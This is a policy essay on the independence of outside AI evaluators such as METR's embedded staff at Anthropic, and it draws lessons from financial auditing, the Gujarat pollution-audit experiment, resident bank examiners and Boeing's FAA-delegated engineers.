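Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues who work on alignment risks, which makes clear that they may talk to METR but not what will happen afterwards. An engineer who mentions a weak safeguard to a colleague can expect the problem to stay inside the company for a while, and perhaps to get some help fixing it. If the engineer tells METR, METR may publish it, and Anthropic can't prevent that by objecting that it is embarrassing. As in the model of disclosure, the possibility of publication gives a nervous engineer a reason to keep quiet, but gives an engineer whose manager has dismissed the problem a reason to talk.

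Nobody has published evidence on which effect is stronger at Anthropic. METR's six staff had been there for about seven weeks by early December. The November study shows that employees cooperate when the company asks them to. METR particularly praised two researchers who met its staff often, collected data and commented on its analysis. But the company had invited METR to study that subject, and McCandlish agreed with much of what METR concluded. An employee who answers questions on an approved topic takes a much smaller risk than one who raises a problem METR hadn't asked about.

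METR has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, which would make it harder for managers to learn who said what. Privacy would help less on small teams, where a precise detail can reveal who gave it, as with Apollo's requests for attestation. Staff at Anthropic also know about Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI, and California's law may not protect them if they report a danger only to METR. Anthropic could promise in writing that it won't punish anyone for what they tell METR in good faith, even if they disclose more than they should have.

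METR could begin to measure how candid employees are with it by recording whether it first learned of each serious problem from testing systems or reading documents, from answers to its questions, or from employees who volunteered the information. A low number of volunteered reports would be hard to interpret, since employees might have nothing to report. It would be more worrying if METR kept finding flaws that several employees already knew about.

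The eleven months without a biological filter would have been a useful test of how quickly METR learns of such problems, but Anthropic disclosed the gap two months before METR's team arrived. If an employee finds a similar gap now, METR will be able to say whether it heard within days from that employee or months later from a draft of the next Risk Report.

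## Financial auditors who also sold advice

Companies that sell shares to the public must hire an outside accounting firm to check their yearly accounts. Investors rely on the firm's opinion, but the company pays for it. Until 2002, many American companies also bought a lot of advice from the same firm, so the auditor was judging a customer and sometimes systems it had helped set up. Researchers have been studying the effects since the 1980s.

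### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. For 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

In February 2001 Andersen's staff met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed the conflicts of interest facing Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, who was earning money from a partnership that did business with the company. According to Fox News (2015), they estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, decided they could manage the risks, and kept the client. Andersen surrendered its licences in 2002 after a criminal conviction over its handling of the Enron audit. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but the firm never recovered,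 according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*.

The audit fee alone gave Andersen a strong reason to avoid a quarrel with Enron, even though people often cite the case as proof that selling advice corrupts an auditor. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Audit Fee Raises Some Brows* (2002) found that the large companies in the Dow Jones index paid an average of $9 million for their audits, and that nine large energy companies paid about $3 million.

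### What Congress banned

Congress responded with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. Section 201 bars a firm from selling certain services to any public company it audits. The Journal of Accountancy lists them:

- bookkeeping
- designing financial information systems
- valuations
- actuarial work
- running the client's internal audit
- management or human resources work
- investment services
- legal and expert services unrelated to the audit

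The firm can still sell all of these to companies it doesn't audit.

Compliance Week reported that Douglas Carmichael, chief auditor of the board that oversees American audit firms, listed four situations that might impair an auditor's independence: the auditor checks its own work, acts as the client's management, argues the client's case, or shares a financial interest with the client. Most of the banned services create one of these situations. For example, a firm that designed a client's accounting system would later have to judge the figures the system produced.

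Auditors may still sell tax advice and other services the law doesn't prohibit. Section 202 requires the client's audit committee, a group of directors independent of management, to approve the work in advance. Managers can no longer reward a lenient auditor with extra work unless the directors agree.

The EU also bans a list of services, and it goes further by limiting an auditor's fees for other work to 70% of its average audit fee over the previous three years. Under that limit, if Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for each of three annual audits, Andersen could have charged it no more than $17.5 million for other work. Britain's regulator told the four largest firms to run their audit and consulting businesses separately by June 2024.

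### Whether advice changed the audits

In 2001 American companies had to start disclosing what they paid their auditors for audits and for other work. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, used these figures to look for signs that auditors were letting clients manage their earnings, which means using the freedom that accounting rules allow to make profits look better or steadier than they are.

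*The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports on a study of 3,074 companies. Those that bought a lot of advice from their auditors were more likely than others to meet analysts' profit forecasts exactly or beat them by one cent a share, and less likely to fall just short. When companies were ranked by the share of their auditor fees spent on services other than auditing, moving a typical company from the lowest quarter to the highest raised its chance of meeting or just beating the forecast by 8%. Heavy buyers of advice also made larger accounting adjustments that their industry's normal pattern did not explain.

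Frankel and colleagues found no such pattern in a third test, which looked for companies whose profits were only slightly higher than the previous year's. Karen Nelson suggested that investors at the time cared more about forecasts. That may be right, although she offered the explanation after the result was known. Companies that paid higher *audit* fees tended to manage their earnings less, which suggests that the amount a client pays isn't the only problem. But a company under pressure to grow might both hire more consultants and manage its earnings more, in which case the advice would not be the cause.

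*Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined a more serious judgment, the *going-concern opinion*, in which an auditor warns that a client may not survive the coming year. Clients dread these opinions because they make raising money harder, so an auditor who wanted to protect its consulting income would issue fewer. DeFond and colleagues found no significant link between going-concern opinions and the fees auditors earned for other services. They suggest that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than losing a client.

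Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, used a third measure, whether a company later had to correct accounts it had already published. They persuaded large audit firms to share detailed fee data in confidence, and matched companies that restated their accounts between 1995 and 2000 with similar companies that did not. In interim figures they sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, the sample had 382 observations from companies that restated and 443 from companies with the same industry and auditor and similar revenue (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2003).

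The results give section 201 little support. Restatements were not significantly more common among companies that paid their auditor more to design financial systems or do internal audit work, both of which Congress had just banned. Restatements did rise with fees for a mixed group of unspecified services. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises a possibility that fits this result, that any harm is limited to a small subset of companies or types of service. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax advice restated less often. Kinney and colleagues took this as a sign that such advice might protect investors, and urged the SEC not to restrict it before doing more research. But they did not know which kinds of tax work mattered, and careful companies may simply buy more tax advice.

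Two decades of further research have not settled whether selling other services makes audits worse. *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) reviewed 124 studies and found no clear evidence that it does, though investors and others tended to trust these audits less. Tax advice seemed less of a problem than other consulting. Of the 14 studies the paper lists on qualified opinions, in which an auditor objects to something in the accounts, six found signs of worse audits where the auditor earned more from other work, six found no significant effect, one found a weak improvement, and one found different effects for different services.

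### Bias, knowledge and appearances

Advising a client can make an auditor better at finding errors but less willing to report them. Quick and colleagues use a standard definition of audit quality, which is the chance that an auditor will both discover a serious misstatement and report it. As an invented example, suppose an auditor who gives no advice finds 60% of serious errors and reports 90% of those, or 54% of all serious errors. An auditor who also advises the client might find 80% but report only 70% of those, or 56% of the total. A study that compared only the shares of all errors reported would show almost no difference, even though the second auditor hid 30% of the errors it found and the first hid 10%.

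An average effect of zero could therefore hide both a bias and a gain in knowledge. *Determinants and consequences of auditor‐provided tax services*, a review of international research, concludes that American studies support the idea that what auditors learn from tax work helps them with the audit, but that results from other countries are mixed.

The measures also capture different decisions. Whether an accounting adjustment is reasonable is a matter of degree, and an auditor who gives way on it will rarely face a lawsuit. But if a client goes bankrupt a few months after a clean report, people will ask why the auditor gave no warning. Auditors may therefore be more accommodating about small judgments than about large ones, which would reconcile Frankel and colleagues' results with DeFond and colleagues'.

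An auditor may issue fewer warnings because its advice helped clients fix their problems before the year ended, in which case its favourable opinions may be correct. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors who earned more from other services issued fewer going-concern opinions to struggling clients, but also made fewer errors in this kind of reporting. Similarly, if the researcher's advice in March improved the biology filter, a "yes" in June could be correct as well as convenient.

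Investors cannot see what an auditor found or kept quiet about, so they react to what is disclosed, such as its fees, and even an unbiased auditor can fail to give them confidence. Frankel and colleagues found modest evidence that share prices fell when companies disclosed unexpectedly high fees to their auditors for non-audit services. International ethics rules for accountants treat the appearance of independence as a separate requirement, which an auditor fails if a reasonable, informed outsider would conclude that its objectivity was compromised.

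### The Gujarat experiment

None of these studies changed who chose the auditor. Companies can use their choice of auditor to look for a more lenient one. The American Accounting Association describes a study of distressed American companies, most of which had shopped for a favourable opinion. Shopping reduced their chance of a going-concern warning, while misstatements in their accounts increased.

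*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when a company can no longer choose its auditor. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an Indian state where heavily polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Many auditors charged less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests they were making some of the numbers up.

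The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
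- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors.

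| | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, old rules | about 85% | 56% |
| Readings within the legal limit, new rules | about 67% | about 62% |
| Readings of airborne particles just below the limit, old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Readings of airborne particles just below the limit, new rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. A cluster of particle readings just below the limit shows that some false reporting continued.

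Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The likely reason is that the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so truthful reports gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to cut pollution.

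Duflo and colleagues introduced the measures as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the effects might fade over a longer period, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with auditors.

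The experiment tests the effect of changing who chooses, pays and checks the monitor. It does not test whether monitors should give advice, because auditors under both sets of rules advised plants on controlling pollution. It does show that monitors can become much more truthful while still giving some advice.

### What AI evaluators can borrow

AI developers still choose their evaluators, much as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors. METR depends on developers for access rather than money, so paying evaluators from a central pool would change less for METR than it did for the Gujarat auditors. Having an outside body assign evaluators would do more, because developers could no longer use access to favour one evaluator over another. Illinois's SB 315 lets developers hire their own auditors, which is closer to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

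Random assignment would be harder in AI, which has far fewer qualified evaluators than the 42 audit firms Gujarat had in the experiment's first year. AI evaluators also need months to learn about a particular developer, whereas auditors can measure smoke from a boiler without that preparation. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, which would suit AI better than a new evaluator every year.

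The re-checks are the hardest part to copy. Two technicians who measure the same pollutant at the same outlet should get similar results, so a large gap suggests one of them was careless or dishonest. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that AI auditing lacks the established tools and measures of financial auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, describes standards for outside assessment as "nascent". If experts can disagree about the same facts, as Cotra argued, a bonus for agreeing with the re-check would reward evaluators for guessing the other evaluator's opinion.

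A second evaluator could check the answers to some questions about AI safety. It could sample traffic at random to see whether the biology filter was on, or compare a company's test records with the dates it reported. Random checks might have exposed Anthropic's eleven-month gap much sooner. They would be less useful for testing the claim that a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

The lack of standards also weakens the pressures that DeFond and colleagues thought kept auditors honest. After a bankruptcy, investors can compare an auditor's work with detailed professional rules and sue. An AI evaluator who approves a dangerous model may never be proved wrong, because the worst outcomes are rare. Even if the evaluator were sued, a court would have few agreed rules for judging negligence. If accountants are most accommodating where the rules leave room for judgment, AI evaluators may be even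 more so, because they have more room. That is a reason to be stricter with them about conflicts of interest, even though the evidence from auditing is mixed.

We also can't learn much about candour from Gujarat, because an auditor can measure a plant's emissions without anyone there confiding in them. An evaluator who relies on engineers to explain where a safeguard is weak might report more truthfully under Gujarat's rules, but the engineers might tell them less.

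The ban on auditing one's own work can be applied without an agreed measure of AI risk. A developer and an evaluator could agree that nobody will judge a safeguard they designed, and that a committee of independent directors must approve any other paid work in advance. They could also publish the fees for that work, including what Anthropic pays Accenture, which owns Anthropic's evaluator Faculty. When the SEC wrote its disclosure rules in 2000, its data suggested that only about a quarter of audit clients bought other services from their auditor. Once companies had to publish the figures, Frankel and colleagues found that more than 95% of the companies in their sample bought such services.

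## Bank examiners and Boeing's certification engineers

When METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices in October 2026, the company compared them to resident bank examiners. As Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains, regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they affect the public. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

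Examiners have worked inside banks for decades, so there is some evidence of how this affects their judgment. At Boeing, some engineers approve the company's aircraft designs on the government's behalf while drawing a Boeing salary. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of working among the people one judges from the effect of working for them.

### Examiners inside banks

Several agencies supervise American banks, including the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). At the largest banks, supervisors keep teams of *resident examiners*, who work there all year. The examiners read internal reports, meet managers, check how the bank handles particular risks, and write up weaknesses that the bank must correct. More senior officials at the agency usually decide on ratings and penalties.

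Many bank examiners felt that they needed bankers' goodwill, even though they can compel answers and so should depend less on candour than a safety adviser does. The statute on onsite examination that Charnock and colleagues cite lets examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed, the part of the Federal Reserve that supervises many of the biggest banks, asked David Beim of Columbia Business School to study its supervision. His confidential 2009 report later became public. Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* quotes its finding that examiners inside banks relied on good relationships with bankers, and often believed "that a non-confrontational style will enhance that process". Beim also described "excessive deference" to the banks and a reluctance to press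 them to change.

These examiners behaved rather like the friendly directors in Adams and Ferreira's model, who intervene less and hear more. This makes some sense even for an examiner with legal powers, who can demand any document but may not know which one to ask for. A helpful banker can point to it. But the examiner may then avoid the confrontation that the document calls for.

Beim also found a problem within the New York Fed itself. As PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) recounts, examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often watered down their findings to fit an institutional consensus. Even an examiner who kept a proper distance from the bank could have a finding weakened as it moved up through the Fed.

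Beim spoke to dozens of employees, but just after a disaster, when people were looking for explanations. The study also had no comparison group of examiners who worked outside the banks. It is good evidence of deference, but weaker evidence that working inside the banks caused it.

### The dismissal of Carmen Segarra

Beim advised the New York Fed to hire expert examiners who weren't afraid to speak up, and to encourage them when they did. In 2011 it hired a group of specialists to strengthen its supervision of nine of the largest financial firms. The specialists included Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who examined Goldman Sachs. According to ProPublica's *Judge Tosses Retaliation Lawsuit by Fired N.Y. Fed Examiner*, the new examiners had to check whether the firms complied with the Federal Reserve's 2008 guidance on managing compliance risk.

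Segarra concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. According to the summary in Midpage's *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank*, she alleged that three New York Fed employees obstructed her examination and pressed her to change her findings. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, about seven months after she started, and she says it did so because she refused to change her findings. In a statement reprinted in Truthout's *Judge Tosses Retaliation Lawsuit by Fired NY Fed Examiner*, the New York Fed said that it bases such decisions "exclusively on individual job performance".

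Segarra sued under a law that protects employees of banking agencies who report a possible violation of a "law or regulation". A federal judge dismissed the case in April 2014. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that the judge called it "fatal" that Segarra had not connected her firing to such a report. The judge also ruled that the 2008 guidance was only advisory, so the law did not protect a report that Goldman had ignored it. In September 2015 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed that she had failed to state a valid claim (*Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y.*, 2015).

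Both courts ruled before any trial, so neither decided why the New York Fed dismissed Segarra or whether she was right about Goldman. She had secretly recorded some of her meetings, and journalists published excerpts in September 2014. The excerpts gave outsiders a rare chance to hear examiners at work, but they can't settle the dispute about her performance over seven months. As with Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI, the public facts are consistent with both sides' accounts.

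The ruling on guidance matters whichever account is true, because much of an examiner's work is judging whether a bank's practices are good enough. That often means applying guidance and experience to practices that are not plainly illegal. The law protected Segarra least when she made these judgments, which were also where a manager could most easily disagree with her.

### Boeing engineers who act for the government

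In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every drawing and test, so it lets large manufacturers do much of the checking under a system called Organization Designation Authorization. At Boeing, engineers known as *authorized representatives* decide whether a design or test meets the FAA's rules and sign approvals on its behalf. They know the aircraft far better than a visiting official could.

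Until 2009, the FAA appointed Boeing's certification engineers itself and dealt with them directly. After that, Boeing chose them and they answered to Boeing's managers. A House of Representatives investigation later concluded that this structure created "inherent conflicts of interest", according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

Boeing had evidence of the problem in November 2016, at the height of its work to get the 737 MAX approved, when it surveyed the engineers and more than 520 replied. A whistleblower gave the results to the investigators, who published them in the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Among the authorized representatives who replied, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and four fifths of those had experienced it in more than one situation. DeFazio and Larsen, two leaders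 of the investigation, wrote to colleagues that 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out to Congress in 2019 that 97% understood the process for reporting pressure. More than 80% were also confident that procedures existed to deal with it, according to The Wall Street Journal. Both figures are compatible with the 29%, because people can know how to make a complaint and still expect to suffer for making it.

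Respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the "dual role" of engineers who served both as Boeing's technical experts and as the FAA's representatives. When Boeing presented the results, it warned that "conflict can occur" when employees "are asked to develop and then approve" the same proposal. The AI safety researcher who judged a filter they had suggested was likewise reviewing their own work.

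The survey recorded what engineers perceived, so it can't show how often pressure changed an approval, and some respondents may have counted an ordinary argument with a manager as undue pressure. But the FAA took the possibility of undue pressure seriously enough to send Boeing two letters of investigation about it, in June 2019 and March 2020, as Claims Journal (2020) reported.

### An alert that didn't work

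The 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Its standard design included an alert to tell pilots when the two disagreed. In July 2015, a supplier corrected a fault in the display software, but the correction also made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which fewer than 20% had. Boeing's staff tested the correction and accepted it without noticing this side effect. The correction disabled a safeguard that everyone assumed was running, as did the setting that switched off Anthropic's biology filters for its contractors.

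Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. An internal review found that the missing alert did not make the aircraft unsafe and that the repair could wait for a software update in 2020. One of the authorized representatives agreed. That October an employee suggested sending pilots a bulletin to tell them "what they may be missing", and a colleague preferred a less prominent notice. Boeing sent neither and did not tell the FAA. Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert by October 2018, when a Lion Air MAX crashed and killed 189 people.

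The crash began when a faulty sensor triggered software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The missing alert did not cause it, but Indonesian investigators concluded that the alert's absence left the crew less aware of what was happening. The FAA and Boeing have said that the alert was not critical to safety, so the representative may well have given an honest and defensible opinion.

But the FAA also said that, once it had approved a design that included the alert, the alert had to work on every aircraft Boeing built. The representative therefore needed to tell the FAA that the aircraft did not match the approved design, whether or not the alert was important. Someone who spends most of the week solving Boeing's problems might treat the mismatch as another problem to weigh against cost and schedule. They could make that mistake without feeling any pressure, so a rule against pressure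 wouldn't correct it.

### Closeness to the people being judged

Bank regulators usually try to keep examiners from growing too close to a bank by *rotation*, moving them to another bank after a few years. American regulators generally limit a lead examiner at a large bank to about five years, but practice varies. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, again criticised the FDIC for not requiring rotation for the case managers on its supervisory teams (Sanneh 2026, *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*).

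Rotation has a drawback, since an examiner who leaves takes knowledge of the bank with them. Suppose an examiner finds more of a bank's problems each year until the third, but becomes less willing to report them. In deciding when to rotate the examiner, a regulator might weigh these two effects against each other.

| Year in the post | Problems found | Share of those reported | Share of all problems reported | Yearly average if the posting ends here |
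|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 90% | 54% | 47% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% | 64% | 53% |
| 4 | 80% | 70% | 56% | 54% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 48% | 52% |

The best posting lasts four years. In a fifth year, an examiner would still find more problems than a new examiner would in their first, but fewer than the yearly average for a whole posting, so the regulator gains by replacing them. If examiners learned more slowly, finding 20% of problems in the first year and 20 points more each year until they reached 80%, the best posting would last five years, and they would find an average of only 42% of problems a year. Rotation is therefore least attractive where a system takes longest to understand. A regulator can reduce the loss by replacing one member of a team at a time.

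Nobody seems to have measured how quickly real examiners become reluctant to report, but two studies come close. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used a rule under which state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same state-chartered banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, and because the schedule is fixed, the gap can't be explained by federal supervisors being assigned worse banks. This shows that a different examiner can reach a different verdict on the same bank, which is the main argument for rotation. But these supervisors worked for different agencies, so the study doesn't show that moving people within one agency would help.

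Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) found in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* that when a federal regulator closed some of its local offices, the banks those offices had supervised borrowed more, paid out more cash and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby that had a different regulator. This is some evidence against keeping examiners at a distance, because if local examiners had mostly been protecting their banks, closing the offices should have made supervision stricter. But examiners who work inside a giant bank may be more strongly influenced by its culture than examiners in a local office.

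Regulators have also considered moving resident examiners out of the banks' buildings, which would keep the same examiners but reduce their daily contact with bank staff. Bloomberg News described a plan to do this, but it was dropped under President Trump, so its effect is unknown.

Neither remedy fits Boeing very well. Its representatives have often worked beside the same colleagues for years and will keep working with them after they sign. Boeing could move an engineer from one aircraft programme to another, but the engineer would still be judging Boeing's work.

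### The next job

An examiner who hopes to work for a bank may avoid offending it. Charnock and colleagues note that American law makes certain senior examiners wait a year after leaving the job before taking paid work from an institution they supervised. They suggest similar cooling-off periods for embedded AI evaluators, though mainly to keep a developer's secrets from reaching its competitors.

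A year is short in a long career, and examiners can still go to a different bank straight away. It isn't clear that the prospect of a job in the industry does much harm. Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs that it made state supervisors lenient, and found none. They attributed the gap between state and federal ratings to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. Being strict might even help an examiner get hired, because a bank may want somebody who has shown that they understand the rules.

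Boeing's certification engineers already work for the company they monitor, so a cooling-off period would not stop its managers from influencing them through promotions. Examiners at the New York Fed were in a similar position with their own superiors, and Beim found that they were afraid to contradict them. Beim recommended hiring bolder people. Segarra's case suggests that this achieves little if managers don't want to hear what the new hires tell them, but it doesn't support that conclusion if the New York Fed was right about her performance.

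### The manager who sets the pay

Unlike resident examiners, who don't depend on the bank for their pay, Boeing's representatives depend on Boeing. Congress tried to protect them in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which it passed after the Lion Air crash and the March 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX killed a total of 346 people.

The law applies to manufacturers of large airliners. They still select the engineers who act for the FAA, but the FAA must approve each one. A manager who interferes with an engineer's work for the FAA can be fined. The law also requires the FAA to assign advisers to keep in touch with the engineers, so that they can communicate with the agency more directly. These changes restore part of the pre-2009 arrangement, but Boeing still pays the engineers.

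The law also required a panel of outside experts to examine the safety culture of companies with this authority. The panel studied Boeing through more than 250 interviews and reported in February 2024. By then, Boeing had reorganised how it managed the engineers. The panel found that the new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate and made the engineers' independence clear. But managers could still punish an engineer through salary decisions and the rankings used to decide whom to lay off first. Employees also doubted that Boeing's channels for reporting safety problems would protect them from retaliation.

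The panel found that Boeing had changed who supervised the engineers' work for the FAA, but other managers could still influence their pay and job security. A company can easily confuse these two kinds of control, and an engineer is likely to care more about the second. The same would be true of an AI safety researcher who reported to someone new on launch decisions but whose bonus still depended on the head of product.

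The evidence about effects is thin. Interviews can show that employees still think retaliation is possible, but not how often it happens. Boeing could improve the evidence by asking the 2016 survey's questions every year and publishing the answers. A fall from 39% would at least suggest progress, but a rise would be ambiguous, because engineers who know more about undue pressure may recognise more of it.

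In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority to certify on its behalf for three years, starting in June. In September it also allowed Boeing to resume the final sign-off on some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a task the FAA had taken over in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. The FAA and Boeing do the sign-offs in alternate weeks, so the FAA can roughly compare the results. If its own inspectors find many more faults than Boeing's staff do on similar aircraft, it has a reason to investigate.

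Banking may be moving towards Boeing's model. In *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, Xiao (2026) reports risk managers' warnings that American authorities are replacing government supervisors with banks' internal auditors, which could compromise the auditors' independence. These auditors report to the board, which gives them more protection than Boeing's engineers had in 2016, but they still work for the bank.

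### Support from headquarters

A monitor also needs superiors who will act on a finding. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve moved many decisions about the largest banks from the New York Fed to its board in Washington and to committees drawn from several of its regional banks. Someone who never meets the bankers has less reason to go easy on them, and it is harder for a local manager to suppress a finding that officials elsewhere expect to see.

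Committees can also keep findings from being acted on. In October 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced that the Fed would reorganise supervision into five regions, each with one leader accountable for all the work there. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) explains that Bowman linked the change to a review of the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. In Bowman's account, the growing number of committees had delayed action and made it hard to see who was responsible. Examiners will stay where they are and keep their current banks, so the reform changes who makes decisions but not how close examiners are to the bankers.

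A single accountable leader makes delay harder to excuse, but also brings back the risk Beim described, that nobody will want to contradict the boss. The Federal Reserve has tried both arrangements but has published nothing that shows which one lets fewer findings get dropped. It could record each serious finding an examiner proposes, who softened or rejected it, and why. Such a record would have been useful in Segarra's case, whichever side it supported.

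The FAA's support was weak because it was slow. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, warned Boeing's leaders in the summer of 2018 that production pressure was endangering safety and asked them to stop the line, but they kept it running. Pierson later wrote to the FAA, which took five months to arrange an interview and did so only after pressure from Congress, according to the House Transportation Committee. There is no evidence that the production problems Pierson described contributed to either crash. But an engineer deciding whether to take a concern past a manager to the FAA would have learned that the agency might not reply for months. The committee also knew of no penalty for Boeing over the missing alert.

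The 2020 law created advisers at the FAA so that Boeing's engineers would have someone there to call. These advisers can help only if the FAA then backs an engineer who delays an aircraft, and such a dispute may never become public.

### METR as a resident examiner

METR's six staff at Anthropic resemble resident examiners in what they can see, but they have much less power to insist on seeing it.

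| | Resident bank examiners | Boeing's authorized representatives | METR's staff at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | A government agency or a Federal Reserve bank | Boeing | METR, a nonprofit |
| Basis for access | Law | Employment, and authority from the FAA | Agreement with Anthropic |
| Who can remove them | Their own agency | Boeing or the FAA | METR, or Anthropic by ending access |
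| After a bad finding | The agency can order changes, impose fines and remove managers | They can withhold approval | METR can publish it |
| What the public learns | Very little | Very little | METR's conclusions, after limited redactions |

The most important difference is that Anthropic can order METR to leave. Goldman could complain about Segarra, but it could not have ordered the New York Fed out of the building. SE Gyges argues that if Dario Amodei believes METR could check Anthropic as a regulator checks a bank, "something has gone badly wrong". Amodei's pledge calls the banking arrangement a precedent for embedding evaluators and doesn't claim that they would have a regulator's powers, but a reader who knows only that bank examiners are strict might easily assume they would.

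Banks can sometimes change their supervisor. In 2007 Countrywide, then a giant mortgage lender, changed its legal form and so moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. That agency was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, and Congress later abolished it. Government employment protects an examiner's independence better when the bank can't switch to another agency. AI developers that can choose between METR, Faculty and other evaluators can also switch, without changing their legal form.

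METR also has an advantage over bank examiners because it can go to the public. The law keeps most of what examiners find secret, so an agency that ignores a finding may never have to explain itself. Publicity may work quite well against a company that cares about its reputation for safety, but it would work less well against one that had decided to accept the criticism, because METR can't fine anyone or stop a launch.

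Size is another weakness in the comparison. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says the analogy "works against" Anthropic because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. Krell expects METR's six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. METR's earlier work suggests that a few people can find serious flaws but can cover only part of a company.

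Rotation would be difficult for METR for the same reason, since it has few replacements to send. But its staff should be easier to rotate than Boeing's engineers, because they have an employer elsewhere to return to. METR could replace one of the six every few months and ask each newcomer to write down what seems odd before their colleagues explain it.

METR would be more like a bank examiner if somebody with legal authority received its findings. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the developer's board or another oversight body. If that fails, they propose that evaluators go to a suitable government body, as embedded assessments mature. They also want the developer to name a senior employee accountable for responding. Until a government can require a developer to let evaluators in, Anthropic could give METR some of an examiner's security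 by promising it access for a fixed period of several years. Anthropic could then end that access early only with the consent of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

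## Probation officers and aviation incident reports: does trust survive?

A guaranteed term of access would keep METR's staff inside Anthropic, but it wouldn't make anyone there confide in them. Probation offers more direct evidence about confiding, since people on probation get help from an officer who can also have them sent to prison. Many still say the officer treats them fairly. Pilots faced a similar choice in 1975, when the FAA asked them to report their own mistakes, and most didn't.

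### Officers who help and report

Probation is a sentence served in the community instead of in prison, and parole is supervised release before the end of a prison term. In both, an officer meets the person regularly, helps with needs such as housing or drug treatment, and checks that they keep to conditions such as a curfew. Breaking a curfew isn't usually a crime, but an officer who reports it can trigger a *revocation*, which may send the person to prison.

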